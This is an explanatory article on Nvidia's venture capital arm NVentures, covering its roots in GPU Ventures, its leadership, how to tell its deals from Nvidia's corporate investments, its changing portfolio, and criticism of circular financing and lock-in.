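# NVentures: how Nvidia founded its venture capital arm and how it grew

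## How Nvidia set up NVentures, 2009–2022

NVentures is the venture capital arm of the American chip company Nvidia. It buys minority stakes in startups to earn a financial return and to enlarge the market for Nvidia's technology. Mohamed "Sid" Siddeek, an investor who worked on Nvidia's 1999 share listing, has led it since about 2021. Its first known investment became public in September 2022. Nvidia had already been backing startups for years, from 2009 under the name GPU Ventures, so it is debatable how much of NVentures was new.

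Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded Nvidia in 1993. It makes graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Customers first bought them for games and video, and now buy them mostly for AI. Wikipedia's article *Nvidia* puts revenue at $215.9 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Nvidia also supplies a lot of software. In ION Analytics' *Dealspeak North America*, Nvidia vice president Malcolm deMayo compared the platform to a three-layer cake, with hardware at the bottom, then code libraries and ready-trained AI models, then kits customers use to write their own applications. Nvidia has a commercial reason to fund startups because those that build on its software will usually need its hardware too, and so will their customers.

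Corporate venture capital is investment in startups by an operating company using its own money. Independent venture firms raise their money from outside investors, as Struta (2024) explained for S&P Global. Both normally invest during a funding round, when a startup sells new shares, usually to several buyers at once. The lead investor negotiates the terms and usually invests the most. A follow-on investment is one made in a company the investor already backs. For example, the building-automation company PassiveLogic, NVentures' first known investment, raised $74 million in September 2025 in a round led by the European firm noa. *Rewiring Autonomy* (2025), PassiveLogic's announcement of the round, lists NVentures among the existing backers, so any new money it put in would have been a follow-on investment.

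### GPU Ventures, 2009–2021

Nvidia announced the GPU Ventures program on March 10, 2009, during a recession. Jeff Herbst, the vice president of business development, ran it. Nvidia planned to invest between $500,000 and $5 million each in young companies that used GPUs, for anything from video enhancement to financial analysis, and to help them with marketing, development and distribution (Nvidia, 2009). Herbst said venture money had become harder to get than it was six to twelve months earlier (Ferguson, 2009, *Nvidia Offering $5 Million for Startups Interested in GPUs*). Nvidia planned to make three to five investments a year.

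The program mostly gave a name to something Nvidia was already doing, which was investing in other companies. It had invested in Keyhole, whose software became Google Earth after Google bought the company, and in Mental Images, which Nvidia later bought. It had also invested in Elemental Technologies, MotionDSP and Right Hemisphere. The best-documented investment is the one in Acceleware, which sold software and GPU systems for technical computing. According to HPCwire, Nvidia put nearly $3 million into Acceleware in January 2007, promoted its software at trade shows and had Nvidia's own sales force pitch the product. Other investors then added $10 million. Herbst wanted more deals like this, in which Nvidia took a small stake as a seal of approval and venture firms followed with larger sums.

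Nvidia's investments were small, averaging roughly $1 million per company. Herbst told HPCwire that Nvidia had spent $4 million to $6 million on startups the year before, and he told Reuters that it had invested in about five companies (Kornblum, 2009, *Nvidia kicks off global search for start-ups*). Nvidia set no money aside for the program, and Herbst said GPU Ventures was not really a venture capital fund because it had no fixed size (Bicheno, 2009, *NVIDIA branches out into venture capitalism*). Nvidia had no limited partners (the outside investors whose money a venture fund manages), so it saw no need for a separate investment arm and paid from its own accounts. It also preferred to let a venture firm lead each round and set the terms.

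At the launch, Herbst told Kornblum that the main goal was to spur uses of Nvidia's chips. He said Nvidia would take minority stakes "when appropriate", but he said little about financial return. More applications for GPUs meant a bigger total market, so even startups using graphics chips from AMD, Nvidia's direct rival, could apply.

By the time Herbst left, the record had grown to more than 40 investments and 20 acquisitions, worth over $8 billion, according to *Thanks to deep learning, we're in biggest tech boom cycle* (Lee, 2022), an interview with him. If that total includes Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of the networking company Mellanox, agreed in 2019, that one deal accounts for most of it. Herbst spent 20 years at Nvidia, so some of the 40 investments may date from before GPU Ventures had a name. If they were all made during the program's twelve years, the rate was a little more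 than three a year, in line with the 2009 plan.

Global Corporate Venturing (2021) reported his departure on July 28, 2021. He and Jay Eum, formerly of Samsung Ventures, co-founded GFT Ventures, an independent firm that backs young AI and data science companies. Its first fund raised $140 million, according to Reuters.

### Siddeek's return

Siddeek had spent most of his career as an investor, whereas Herbst had been a business development executive. But Siddeek's connection with Nvidia predated GPU Ventures. Nvidia said in a December 2023 article on its investing that one of his first jobs was carrying presentation materials between investor meetings for Huang when Nvidia was still a startup. *Mohamed "Sid" Siddeek*, a biography published by the drug-discovery company Genesis Molecular AI, adds that he was on the team for Nvidia's 1999 share listing and worked at Nvidia in the early 2000s.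 It lists these separately, so he may have worked on the listing for an outside adviser.

His career after that is less well documented. Struta called him a former SoftBank investment professional. InforCapital, an investor database, lists SoftBank's Vision Fund, the private equity firm KKR and the bank Morgan Stanley as earlier employers in *NVIDIA's NVentures*. InforCapital is a weak source, because its list of NVentures' holdings includes Cohere and CoreWeave, which Nvidia counts among its corporate development team's investments. His job at SoftBank is better supported than the other two.

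Mohamed Siddeek became head of NVentures in September 2021, about two months after Herbst left, according to Siddeek's profile on The Org, a site that collects company organization charts. The timing suggests that Siddeek succeeded Herbst, but none of the accounts of either man's move describes it that way.

### The first known deal: PassiveLogic

On September 20, 2022, PassiveLogic (2022) announced an investment from NVentures. The company, based in Salt Lake City, makes software and hardware that control a building's climate, lighting, security and other equipment. An architect, engineer, contractor or owner first assembles a digital twin, a virtual model of the building and its equipment, in a format called Quantum. The user tests the controls on the model before using them in the real building, where a controller named Hive reads the sensors and runs the equipment without relying on a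 distant data center. PassiveLogic claimed that Hive was ten times faster to install than conventional systems and that the company's technology could save a third of a building's energy, but it was still preparing to launch with its first customers.

PassiveLogic did not disclose how much Nvidia invested. Evans (2022), in *Nvidia Invests $15M in Autonomous Building Platform*, and VentureBeat both reported $15 million from Nvidia. TechBuzz, a Utah outlet, instead reported a $15 million round led by NVentures, following a $34 million Series B. A lead investor usually invests alongside others, but PassiveLogic named no one else who put in new money. NVentures probably supplied all or nearly all of the $15 million, though unnamed investors may have contributed small amounts. After the round, PassiveLogic had raised more than $80 million in total from backers including Addition and Brookfield.

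Siddeek publicly justified the investment as an ordinary venture investor would, praising PassiveLogic's plan for buildings that run themselves, its team's technical and industry expertise, and a product he thought differed clearly from its competitors'. Other details in the announcement show the benefit to Nvidia. PassiveLogic already ran its technology on Jetson, Nvidia's line of small computers for robots and other devices, and belonged to Inception, Nvidia's free support program for startups. The two companies also planned to work together on digital twins, GPUs and compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip.

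PassiveLogic's chief executive, Troy Harvey, described the link with Omniverse, Nvidia's software for building and simulating 3D worlds, in an interview with VentureBeat. Omniverse and Quantum both describe physical things in digital form. Omniverse deals mainly with shape and appearance, and it exchanges models with other design tools through Universal Scene Description, a common format for 3D scenes. Quantum describes how components and equipment act on one another. In the combined workflow, a team would set its goals, try out designs and automate the controls in PassiveLogic's tools, then use Omniverse to view, animate and explore the building in 3D. PassiveLogic's software would run the AI inside the building, on Nvidia chips.

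If the plan worked, Nvidia would gain from the chips in each controlled building and from a new group of Omniverse users. In September 2022 it was still a plan that the investment was meant to advance. PassiveLogic kept growing, and by 2025 it was looking at data centers as well as ordinary buildings (Axios, 2025).

### How new was NVentures?

ION Analytics, drawing on its deal news service Mergermarket, reported in early 2024 that Nvidia had retired the GPU Ventures name while much of the team and investment focus remained. On that account, NVentures looks like mostly a new name for an existing operation. InforCapital likewise mentions team members with long careers in Nvidia's business development. The PassiveLogic deal would also have suited Herbst, because it gave money and technical help to a young company that was already building on Nvidia hardware and might help sell more of it.

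The ION sentence, however, describes GPU Ventures as a name Nvidia used for some of its corporate investments, which are the stakes it takes directly through its corporate development team. It does not specify where the old staff went. Some may have joined Siddeek, and others may have stayed with corporate development, which continued to invest alongside NVentures. The evidence therefore shows continuity for Nvidia as a whole but only partly establishes it for NVentures.

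Nvidia saw no need for a separate venture arm in 2009, but it had one by January 2024, when Struta referred to it by its legal name, NVentures LLC. Herbst put the growth of the GPU market first, whereas Nvidia's 2023 article lists strong financial returns as an aim of NVentures, alongside the growth of its ecosystem. The $15 million for PassiveLogic was three times the upper limit Nvidia set in 2009 and more than twice what it spent on all its startups in 2008. Nvidia was also far richer by 2022, so the size alone is little evidence of a change in approach. If TechBuzz was right that NVentures led the round, it also departed from Herbst's preference for following a venture firm. Overall, NVentures looks like a new organization for a practice Nvidia had followed since before 2009, with a professional investor in charge and an aim of earning returns.

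### When NVentures began

Published founding dates range from 2021 to early 2023. Much of the disagreement goes away once the separate steps have their own dates.

| Step | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Siddeek takes the post | September 2021 | The Org; InforCapital gives only the year |
| Nvidia creates the legal entity, NVentures LLC | Unknown; no later than January 2024 | Struta uses the name |
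| First known investment | Announced September 20, 2022 | PassiveLogic |
| Public introduction | September 21, 2022 | PassiveLogic |

The last two dates are well supported. In its announcement, PassiveLogic invited readers to a session the next day at GTC, Nvidia's technology conference. The session was titled as an introduction to Nvidia's venture capital group and its "inaugural portfolio companies". The plural implies that NVentures had other holdings by then and that PassiveLogic was the first to be announced, though perhaps not the first to get money. ION Analytics also places the first commitment in September 2022, but companies can announce a deal weeks after signing it.

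Neither Nvidia's 2023 article nor its current web page, NVIDIA's *NVentures*, gives a founding date. The closest Nvidia comes is the catalogue entry for the GTC session, which presented Siddeek as head of Nvidia's "newly formed NVentures". The text survives in a copy of the catalogue on a blog, *AIworld* (2024). The blog is not an authoritative source, but PassiveLogic's announcement independently confirms the session. The same copy includes a November 2021 panel on venture capital, for which Nvidia listed its head of corporate development, Vishal Bhagwati, and three other executives. Siddeek was not among them, although by The Org's date he had been in his post for two months. His absence is weak evidence that Nvidia was still setting up NVentures.

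InforCapital gives 2021 as the year NVentures was established, which matches the hiring, but also says the unit "formally emerged in early 2023". The September 2022 deal and session rule out early 2023 as the launch date. Some databases give May 2022, but no documented step falls in that month. Nvidia may have registered the LLC then, but that is a guess that only the registration record could settle. Without that record, it is safest to say that Siddeek took charge in 2021, probably in September, and that Nvidia introduced NVentures publicly in September 2022.

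## How to tell which part of Nvidia made an investment

Nvidia normally invests in startups either directly, through its corporate development team, or through NVentures. Nvidia described both in its December 2023 article, along with the Inception program, which requires no equity. The best evidence of which one invested is the investor's exact name in the startup's own announcement. If that name is just "NVIDIA", it can remain unclear which one invested, as it does for all five British stakes that Jensen Huang announced in October 2026.

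### The three channels

| | Corporate investments | NVentures | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Vishal Bhagwati | Mohamed "Sid" Siddeek | Jeff Herbst in 2020; the 2023 article names no one |
| What the startup gives | A stake | A minority stake | No equity or fees, only up-to-date company details |
| What it receives | Money and joint work with Nvidia | Money, access to Nvidia's technical teams, help with sales | Technical help, training, discounts, cloud credits |
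| Stated purpose | Joint innovation, a better platform, a larger ecosystem | Strong financial returns, a larger ecosystem | Supporting startups and connecting them to investors |
| Size | No typical figure published; $30 billion for OpenAI | No typical figure published; a reported $15 million for PassiveLogic | No investment |

Bhagwati came to Nvidia from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, where he was finance chief of the AI and high-performance computing business, according to Struta. Both investing teams aim to enlarge Nvidia's ecosystem, the companies that build on its technology.

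Nvidia's direct investments can be far larger than any known NVentures investment. In February 2026, Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. That is 2,000 times the sum reported for PassiveLogic, and its size alone makes it very unlikely that the money came from NVentures.

Safe Superintelligence, the AI lab that Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, announced a "substantial" investment from Nvidia on July 27, 2026. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that neither company disclosed the amount. The lab, valued at $32 billion, had no product or revenue. It expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, and the deal gave it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest computing platform. The lab named Nvidia as the investor and described a long-term partnership. Both details fit Nvidia's account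 of its corporate investments, which suggests that the corporate development team probably made this one.

A startup can join Inception without selling Nvidia any shares. NVIDIA's *For Startups Building What’s Next in AI* states that the program has no application fees, membership fees or equity requirements. Members get free self-paced courses, cheaper workshops and advice on which Nvidia products suit their work. Inception is easy to mistake for an investor because Nvidia's article counts it among three ways the company "invests in the ecosystem", and Struta describes it as an incubator through which Nvidia invests. A member can also have NVentures as a shareholder, as PassiveLogic does.

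Finkle's *Inception* reports that the program had over 6,000 members in 2020. By December 2023, it had over 17,000 in more than 125 countries. Nvidia now offers outside investors a view of "over 30,000" AI startups. That is probably the current membership, although Nvidia does not explicitly call them Inception members.

Through the VC Alliance, its network for outside investors, Nvidia offers members introductions to founders, pitch events and briefings on technology and the market. Members can also refer their portfolio companies to Inception, which reviews those applications faster. Venture firms, corporate venture arms, accelerators, incubators and family offices can apply if they have a record of backing relevant startups. Lenders, consultancies and crypto-only investors generally cannot, and neither can firms based mainly in restricted countries, including China and Russia.

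NVentures' page directs investors who want to invest alongside it to the Alliance, but Alliance members invest their own money. The investment firms Coatue and Mayfield are both members, and if either takes part in a funding round, that is not evidence that Nvidia did.

### How to attribute a deal

The startup's own announcement is the first place to check, because the company knows who bought its shares. In September 2025, the quantum computing company QuEra announced an investment from "NVentures (NVIDIA’s venture capital arm)", in a release that insideHPC's *Quantum* (2025) reprinted. This wording shows that the investment came from NVentures and not another part of Nvidia.

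Headlines and summaries often shorten the investor's name, and "NVIDIA" on its own could mean either team, so it helps to check the full text. Pulse 2.0's *Terray Therapeutics Receives Investment From NVIDIA* names only the parent company in its headline, but the article identifies NVentures as the investor in Terray, a drug-discovery company. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Secures Investment From NVentures, Expands $230 Million Financing Round* (2025) uses both "NVIDIA" and "NVentures" in one short summary.

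Next, check Nvidia's portfolio pages. The 2023 article lists these five companies as follows:

| Company | Business | Nvidia's category in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesia | AI-generated video for businesses | NVentures |
| Twelve Labs | AI models that interpret video | NVentures |
| Cohere | AI for automating business tasks | Corporate investments |
| Hugging Face | A hub for sharing AI models | Corporate investments |
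| CoreWeave | Cloud computing | Corporate investments |

A listing like this is strong evidence, but a company's absence from it proves little. The article reports 19 NVentures investments but names only 18 companies, and it reports 14 corporate investments but names only 12. The corporate count also covers only announcements since the start of 2023. NVIDIA's more recent NVentures page includes later additions, such as the robotics company Skild AI, and describes the portfolio as "curated". A listing also doesn't cover every round, so a company listed under one team could have received an earlier or later investment from the other.

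A startup's line of business is a less reliable guide to which part of Nvidia invested in it than the list it appears on. Runway and Synthesia both make AI video tools, but Runway is on the corporate list and Synthesia is on the NVentures list. In drug discovery, Recursion is a corporate investment, while Terray and six others are NVentures investments.

Regulatory filings are the third source to check. Nvidia's own accounts give totals but do not divide them between the two teams. For example, the $872 million in cash that Struta reports for the first nine months of 2023 is a single figure. Once a startup has gone public, as CoreWeave did in March 2025, filings can confirm the size of Nvidia's holding, but a parent company may report its subsidiaries' shares together with its own. For private American startups, the usual notice of a share sale (Form D) gives the amount raised but not the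 buyers. British filings are more useful because private companies report their shareholders to the public register, Companies House. An entry for "NVentures LLC" would show that NVentures holds the shares, but the register may list only a nominee, a firm that holds shares on someone else's behalf. The information can also appear months after the deal.

Databases are best used last, mainly to find rounds and dates that can then be checked against an announcement. MergerLinks' *NVentures led a $230m Series B round in QuEra Computing* (2025) correctly identifies NVentures as an investor but wrongly lists it as the lead. QuEra announced the round in February 2025, and NVentures' investment expanded it seven months later.

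InforCapital makes a more serious mistake by crediting NVentures with CoreWeave, Hugging Face, Databricks and Runway, all of which Nvidia's 2023 article lists as corporate investments. It also credits NVentures with OpenAI, xAI and Mistral AI. Nvidia's article does not mention those three, but InforCapital's list is poor evidence for them because it conflicts with Nvidia's on the other four. The OpenAI entry describes the portfolio as of 2025, so it cannot refer to the $30 billion commitment.

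The error probably arose because InforCapital treated all of Nvidia's stakes in private companies as NVentures' portfolio. It values NVentures' holdings at about $300 million in early 2023, close to the $288 million Struta gives for all of Nvidia's private stakes at the start of that year.

Older deals also need care because Jeff Herbst, who ran GPU Ventures, was head of Inception as well in 2020, according to Finkle. He therefore dealt both with startups in which Nvidia owned shares and with thousands that it only supported. A startup that mentions help from Herbst's team may never have sold Nvidia any shares. If it did sell some before September 2021, when Siddeek took charge of NVentures, the buyer was almost certainly not NVentures.

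### The British stakes of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, at an event in London, Huang announced planned investments in Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane. Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026) attributes the investments only to Nvidia, as do Butcher's *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia* (2026) and the later reports on individual rounds. These reports don't establish which Nvidia team is behind any of the five.

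The wider context slightly favors the corporate development team. The stakes build on a £2 billion commitment to British startups from September 2025, and NVIDIA (2025) named five venture firms as partners in that commitment without mentioning NVentures. Huang also announced investments in four French startups on the same European tour. Tech.eu's *Nvidia invests in four German startups* (2026) reported that four German investments followed as part of a $10 billion European pledge. Country-wide pledges from a chief executive look more like company strategy than a venture team's individual choices. Even so, Nvidia could meet such a pledge through both teams. Butcher lists Synthesia and Basecamp Research among Nvidia's existing British holdings, and Nvidia's own pages assign both to NVentures.

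Coverage of Riverlane, which makes chips and software that correct errors in quantum computers, provides the most evidence. The company raised $140 million on November 30 at a valuation above $1.2 billion. *Nvidia and AMD back UK quantum startup Riverlane’s $140M round* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "Nvidia" next to "AMD Ventures". Axios (2026) used the same two names in August for a $1.1 billion round at River AI, an open-source AI startup. If NVentures had invested, a reporter who named AMD's venture arm might be expected to name Nvidia's too. Kahn (2025) did name NVentures in reporting a $100 million round at CuspAI, which develops AI for chemistry.

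This is weak evidence that the corporate development team invested in Riverlane, because reporters sometimes shorten a venture arm's name to its parent company's. For example, *Quantum Startup Riverlane Raises $140 Million At $1.2 Billion Valuation* (Alois, 2026) shortened "AMD Ventures" to "AMD" for the same round. Riverlane had already worked with Nvidia on using GPUs in error correction, but that technical partnership is consistent with an investment by either team.

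Boltz develops AI models for drug discovery. Tech.eu's *London-based Boltz raises $110M Series A* (2026) appeared on November 19, five weeks after Huang's announcement, so Nvidia may well have invested in that round. Nvidia's 2023 lists included seven drug discovery companies backed by NVentures and one, Recursion, backed by the corporate side. Because of that exception, Boltz's field is only a hint that NVentures made the investment.

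Hiverge uses AI agents to search for faster or cheaper algorithms for businesses. It raised $40 million on December 3 in a round led by the venture firm Plural. *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge* (Dina, 2026) lists "NVIDIA" as a participant, which could mean either team.

For Foresight and Prima Mente, the evidence shows only that Nvidia planned to invest, not which team would do so. Foresight sells software that helps companies build data centers faster. Macquarie Capital led its last round before Huang's announcement, a $25 million Series A in March 2026. Prima Mente builds AI models to find subtypes of Alzheimer's and other brain diseases, and possible drug targets. It was already training these models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, but being an existing customer does not indicate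 which team would invest.

Companies House is the most likely place to find an answer once the startups have reported their new shareholders. Boltz could be harder to trace. Nvidia calls it a London company, but Butcher found that funding databases list it as a Boston spinout from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If its parent company is American, the British register would show who owns the local subsidiary but not who owns the parent.

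## How NVentures chooses companies and what they receive

NVentures looks first for startups that matter to Nvidia's business, usually because they already use its chips or software. It also wants to earn a return. Besides money, it can offer engineering help, access to customers and introductions to other investors. Critics say Nvidia uses its investments to pay for its own sales. That criticism applies more to Nvidia's huge stakes in AI labs than to most known NVentures deals, although some of NVentures' support ties startups more closely to Nvidia's technology.

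### Relevance and returns

Siddeek told the Financial Times in December 2023 that Nvidia's most important criterion for investing in startups was relevance, by which he meant that they use Nvidia's technology and build their businesses on it. He could not think of a company Nvidia had invested in that did not use its products. Slashdot's *Nvidia Emerges as Leading Investor in AI Companies* reproduces this part of the interview.

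In a July 2026 interview with TechCrunch, Sydney Sykes, who runs Nvidia's partnerships with venture firms, explained how corporate investors choose startups. Like other venture firms, they weigh a startup's finances, team, market and risks, but they also ask their own product teams whether it matters to the parent company. If it doesn't, even a fast-growing startup will probably get no money. Sykes added that a relationship with Nvidia rarely begins with an investment, because the venture arm can make only a limited number each year. More often, a startup joins Inception, gets technical help and then works with an Nvidia product team. This account comes from an automated summary, Recall's *Nvidia's Sydney Sykes on Winning Corporate Venture Capital Deals* (2026), so the details may be slightly off, but it matches PassiveLogic's path from Inception to an NVentures investment.

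Relevance and financial return go together when a startup needs more Nvidia hardware as it grows, since its success raises both the value of NVentures' stake and Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's engineers can also help NVentures judge whether a technology works. The two aims conflict when a startup looks very profitable but has no use for Nvidia, because Siddeek's rule would exclude it. They could also conflict after an investment. If a drug company switched to a rival's chips to train its models more cheaply, NVentures would gain as a shareholder, but Nvidia would lose a customer. Nvidia's 2023 article does not rank the two aims, but Siddeek's remark puts relevance first.

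### What companies get besides money

Startups that train their own AI models probably gain most from the technical help. Nvidia's engineers know which software libraries to use and how to make training and inference (running a finished model) more efficient. Nvidia can also help startups reach buyers through its large sales force and its solution architects, who design systems for customers. Nvidia acknowledged in the 2023 article that these investments also add to its own research and development.

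Founders have given more specific accounts, though Nvidia chose which ones to publish. Andrew Smith of Outrider, which automates the yards where trucks pick up and drop off trailers, valued NVentures' contacts both inside Nvidia and across the industry. Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia mentioned advice from Nvidia's AI experts. In a testimonial, Anne Osdoit of the surgical robot company Moon Surgical praised NVentures' "insightful diligence", the checks an investor makes before buying shares.

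NVentures also takes part in some companies' board meetings. The Org, a third-party site, lists Siddeek as a board observer at PolyAI, Abridge, unstructured.io and Carbon Robotics, though these roles are less certain than if the companies had announced them. An observer can attend meetings and question managers but has no vote. Charm Therapeutics' chief executive, Laksh Aithani, has praised the NVentures team's "critical eye in the boardroom", which suggests that someone from NVentures attends Charm's board meetings, with or without a vote.

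### Three deals from 2023

CHARM Therapeutics is a London company that designs cancer drugs. Its DragonFold software predicts the shape that a protein and a small drug molecule take together, which helps show whether the drug will bind. In May 2023 CHARM announced an investment from NVentures without disclosing the amount. *CHARM Therapeutics*, a profile by the data provider Speeda Edge, puts it at $20 million. That figure is plausible because CHARM had raised $50 million in 2022 and reported a total of $70 million after the NVentures deal.

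Nvidia also helped Charm set up a cluster of 128 A100 data-center GPUs on Charm's premises. Aithani called the cluster "transformative" for training Charm's models. He did not say who paid for the chips. If Charm bought them, some of NVentures' money may have gone back to Nvidia as revenue.

In September 2025 CHARM Therapeutics (2025) announced an $80 million Series B and plans to begin trials of a leukemia drug in early 2026. The venture firms NEA and SR One led the round, and Nvidia invested again. The company listed this investor only as "NVIDIA", but it had used the same short name in its 2023 list of backers, so NVentures probably made this investment too.

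Seurat Technologies, which 3D-prints metal parts, is a less obvious choice for a chip company. NVentures and a climate fund from the investment firm Capricorn led its $99 million Series C, according to Seurat's October 2023 announcement, reprinted by AM Chronicle. Honda, Denso, Porsche's holding company and General Motors' venture arm also invested. Seurat wanted to build printing factories near its customers. Its pilot plant near Boston could make more than 25 tons of parts a year, and the company had commitments to make 59 tons of turbine components for Siemens Energy over six years. Six customers had also signed letters of intent that Seurat valued at more than $750 million, though such letters usually do not oblige anyone to buy.

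The announcement mentions no Nvidia chips, software or engineers. Siddeek's comment linked Seurat only in general terms to accelerated computing, the use of GPUs to speed up calculations. Seurat may well use GPUs in its design or printing work, but it still looks more like an ordinary financial investment than Charm does.

Flywheel's software organizes medical scans so that researchers can train AI on them. According to Flywheel's *Revolutionizing Medical AI Development*, Novalis LifeSciences and NVentures co-led its $54 million Series D in June 2023. Microsoft also invested. The only new director named in the announcement was Novalis's founder, Marijn Dekkers, a former chief executive of Bayer.

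Flywheel's chief executive, Jim Olson, called NVentures "absolutely key" to building the syndicate, the group of investors in the round. Flywheel also connected its platform to MONAI, a toolkit for medical-imaging AI that Nvidia helped create, and launched a version on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so two of its shareholders were also its technology partners. Novalis led a later round too, this time with the venture firm 8VC. Flywheel (2026) gives the size of that round as $27.5 million in the headline of its announcement and $25 million in the text.

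### How the portfolio changed

Half of the 18 NVentures companies that Nvidia named in December 2023 worked in drug discovery, medical imaging or surgery. One of them, Evozyne, raised $81 million that September to develop drugs with generative AI. Fidelity and OrbiMed led the round, and NVentures took part, according to Latham & Watkins (2023), the law firm that represented NVentures.

Nvidia's current page for NVentures has a different emphasis. Of the ten companies it highlights, seven work in robotics.

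| Field | Companies Nvidia named in December 2023 | Companies Nvidia highlights in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery and biology | Genesis, Inceptive, Terray, Charm, Evozyne, Generate, Superluminal | Basecamp Research |
| Medical imaging and surgery | Flywheel, Moon Surgical | None |
| Manufacturing, buildings and logistics | Machina Labs, Seurat, PassiveLogic, Outrider | None |
| AI models and developer tools | MindsDB, Twelve Labs, Luma AI, Synthesia, Replicate | None |
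| Robotics | None listed separately | Skild AI, Generalist AI, Agility Robotics, 1X, Bedrock Robotics, Flexion, Vention |
| Energy for data centers | None | Emerald AI |
| AI for science | None | Edison Scientific |

The 2026 column lists only selected companies, so it is better evidence of what Nvidia wants to promote than of how many companies NVentures has in its portfolio in each field. Machina Labs and Outrider also use robots, so the shift is a little smaller than it looks.

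Skild AI illustrates why robotics suits NVentures. It is developing one AI model to control many kinds of robots and trains it in simulated environments with Nvidia's Isaac Lab and Cosmos software. Skild therefore needs Nvidia's technology long before it has many robots in use. Garfinkle (2026) lists NVentures among the investors in Skild's $1.4 billion round of January 2026, which SoftBank led. Edison Scientific also builds on Nvidia software. Its AI system, Kosmos, reads scientific papers and proposes new hypotheses, using an Nvidia model to extract their figures, tables and equations.

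The energy investments fit Siddeek's 2023 rule only loosely. In June 2025, TerraPower, a nuclear company founded by Bill Gates, announced that NVentures had joined its $650 million funding round (TerraPower, 2025). This was NVentures' first energy investment, according to De Chant (2025). Siddeek's reason, quoted by GeekWire, was that nuclear energy would become more vital as AI grew. By that reasoning, TerraPower is relevant because it could help power data centers that use Nvidia chips, even if it uses few itself.

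Emerald AI has a closer link to Nvidia. Its software coordinates a data center's computing work with on-site batteries and generators so the center can draw less power from the grid when supply is tight, which can help new data centers get connected sooner. Radical Ventures, another Emerald shareholder, argues that Nvidia's strategy is more about removing obstacles to AI's growth than immediate sales. Radical has an interest in presenting Nvidia favorably, but the two energy deals support its view.

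NVentures has backed competing designs in quantum computing. QuEra builds its machines from atoms, while PsiQuantum uses particles of light. In September 2025, PsiQuantum announced a $1 billion round and a technical collaboration with Nvidia. Quantum Computing Report lists NVentures among the new investors.

These rounds are far larger than the three from 2023. But companies seldom disclose how much each investor put in, so a larger round does not necessarily mean that NVentures invested more.

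### Does Nvidia pay for its own sales?

Suppose Nvidia buys $1 billion of shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends the money on Nvidia chips. Critics call this circular financing. Nvidia reports $1 billion in sales that its own investment funded, and investors may mistake those sales for independent demand. If the lab then fails, Nvidia loses both a customer and the value of its shares.

Another concern is that startups may become locked in to Nvidia's technology. Developers can download CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, for free, but code written for it does not run directly on other companies' GPUs, and rewriting it can be slow and expensive. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, argues in *Nvidia's Investment Boom* that early investments bring startups into this system and sustain demand for Nvidia's chips. Its main example of circular investment is Nvidia's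 2025 plan to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI, which came with agreements for OpenAI to buy Nvidia systems. Nvidia later cut the investment to $30 billion.

Bill Kovacic, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told the Financial Times that competition authorities were "keen" to examine large investments by a dominant company. They would want to know whether it was buying stakes so that startups would deal only with it. He also said that investing in one's customers could be beneficial. IEEE ComSoc's copy of the article includes a harsher view from Nate Koppikar, a short seller (an investor who profits when share prices fall). He said Nvidia was using its money "to keep purchasers alive", and gave the example of Applied Digital, a struggling data-center company that got $160 million in September 2024 from investors led by Nvidia.

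Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, has called Nvidia's investing "overreaching". Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, calls it a flywheel, according to *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026). Much of the money has gone to AI labs and to cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which buy Nvidia's GPUs and rent them out.

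Nvidia denies that it requires the companies it funds to use its technology. It told the Financial Times that every company should be free to choose its own technology and that Nvidia wins business on merit. This answers Kovacic's concern about exclusivity if the private contracts contain no such requirement. It answers the concern about lock-in less well, because Siddeek's rule already favors companies that depend on Nvidia, so Nvidia has little need to require them to use its technology. OpenAI's behavior is better evidence against lock-in. Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* reported that OpenAI had released its own chip for running AI models, although it still used Nvidia's for training.

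Huang responds to the charge of circular financing by saying that Nvidia supplies only a small fraction of the capital that leading AI developers need, according to an Observer article excerpted in Climateer Investing's *Jensen Huang’s A.I. Bets Beyond GPUs* (2026). Nvidia supplied $30 billion of OpenAI's $110 billion round, or 27%, which is not a small fraction. Huang's claim is more plausible if he means everything the labs will spend over several years.

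These arguments are mainly about the largest deals. Garfinkle (2026), in *Life after Jensen*, reported PitchBook's estimate that Nvidia had invested $189 billion in 2026, of which $172 billion (91%) went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Those totals probably include other investors' money, since Kress had put Nvidia's own investment in leading AI labs at nearly $50 billion a few months earlier.

NVentures' known deals are too small to prop up Nvidia's sales in the same way. A hundred investments the size of the one reported for Charm would total $2 billion. Even if the startups spent all of it on Nvidia chips, that would be less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Many of the startups also have other things to buy. Seurat needed printers and factories, and TerraPower is building a power plant.

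The lock-in argument fits NVentures better. On its NVentures page, Nvidia presents help with embedding its technology in a startup's products as a benefit of the partnership. Charm's cluster and Flywheel's link to MONAI are examples, and both could make it harder to switch to another supplier later. They were also useful to the companies, and neither company's announcement mentions an exclusive arrangement with Nvidia.

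NVentures could influence demand more as it joins larger rounds. A robotics company with $1.4 billion can buy far more computing power than Charm could, and most of that money may come from other investors. If NVentures helps attract those investors, as Olson said it did for Flywheel, it could add more to Nvidia's sales than it invests.

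## How to count NVentures' deals, 2022–2026

PitchBook, a company that tracks startup funding, counts 30 NVentures deals in 2025, up from one or two in 2022. By the start of 2026, NVentures had probably made between 70 and 85 investments. The 2026 counts published so far cover only part of the year or only large rounds, and most do not count NVentures separately. Nvidia publishes the total value of its stakes but not NVentures' share.

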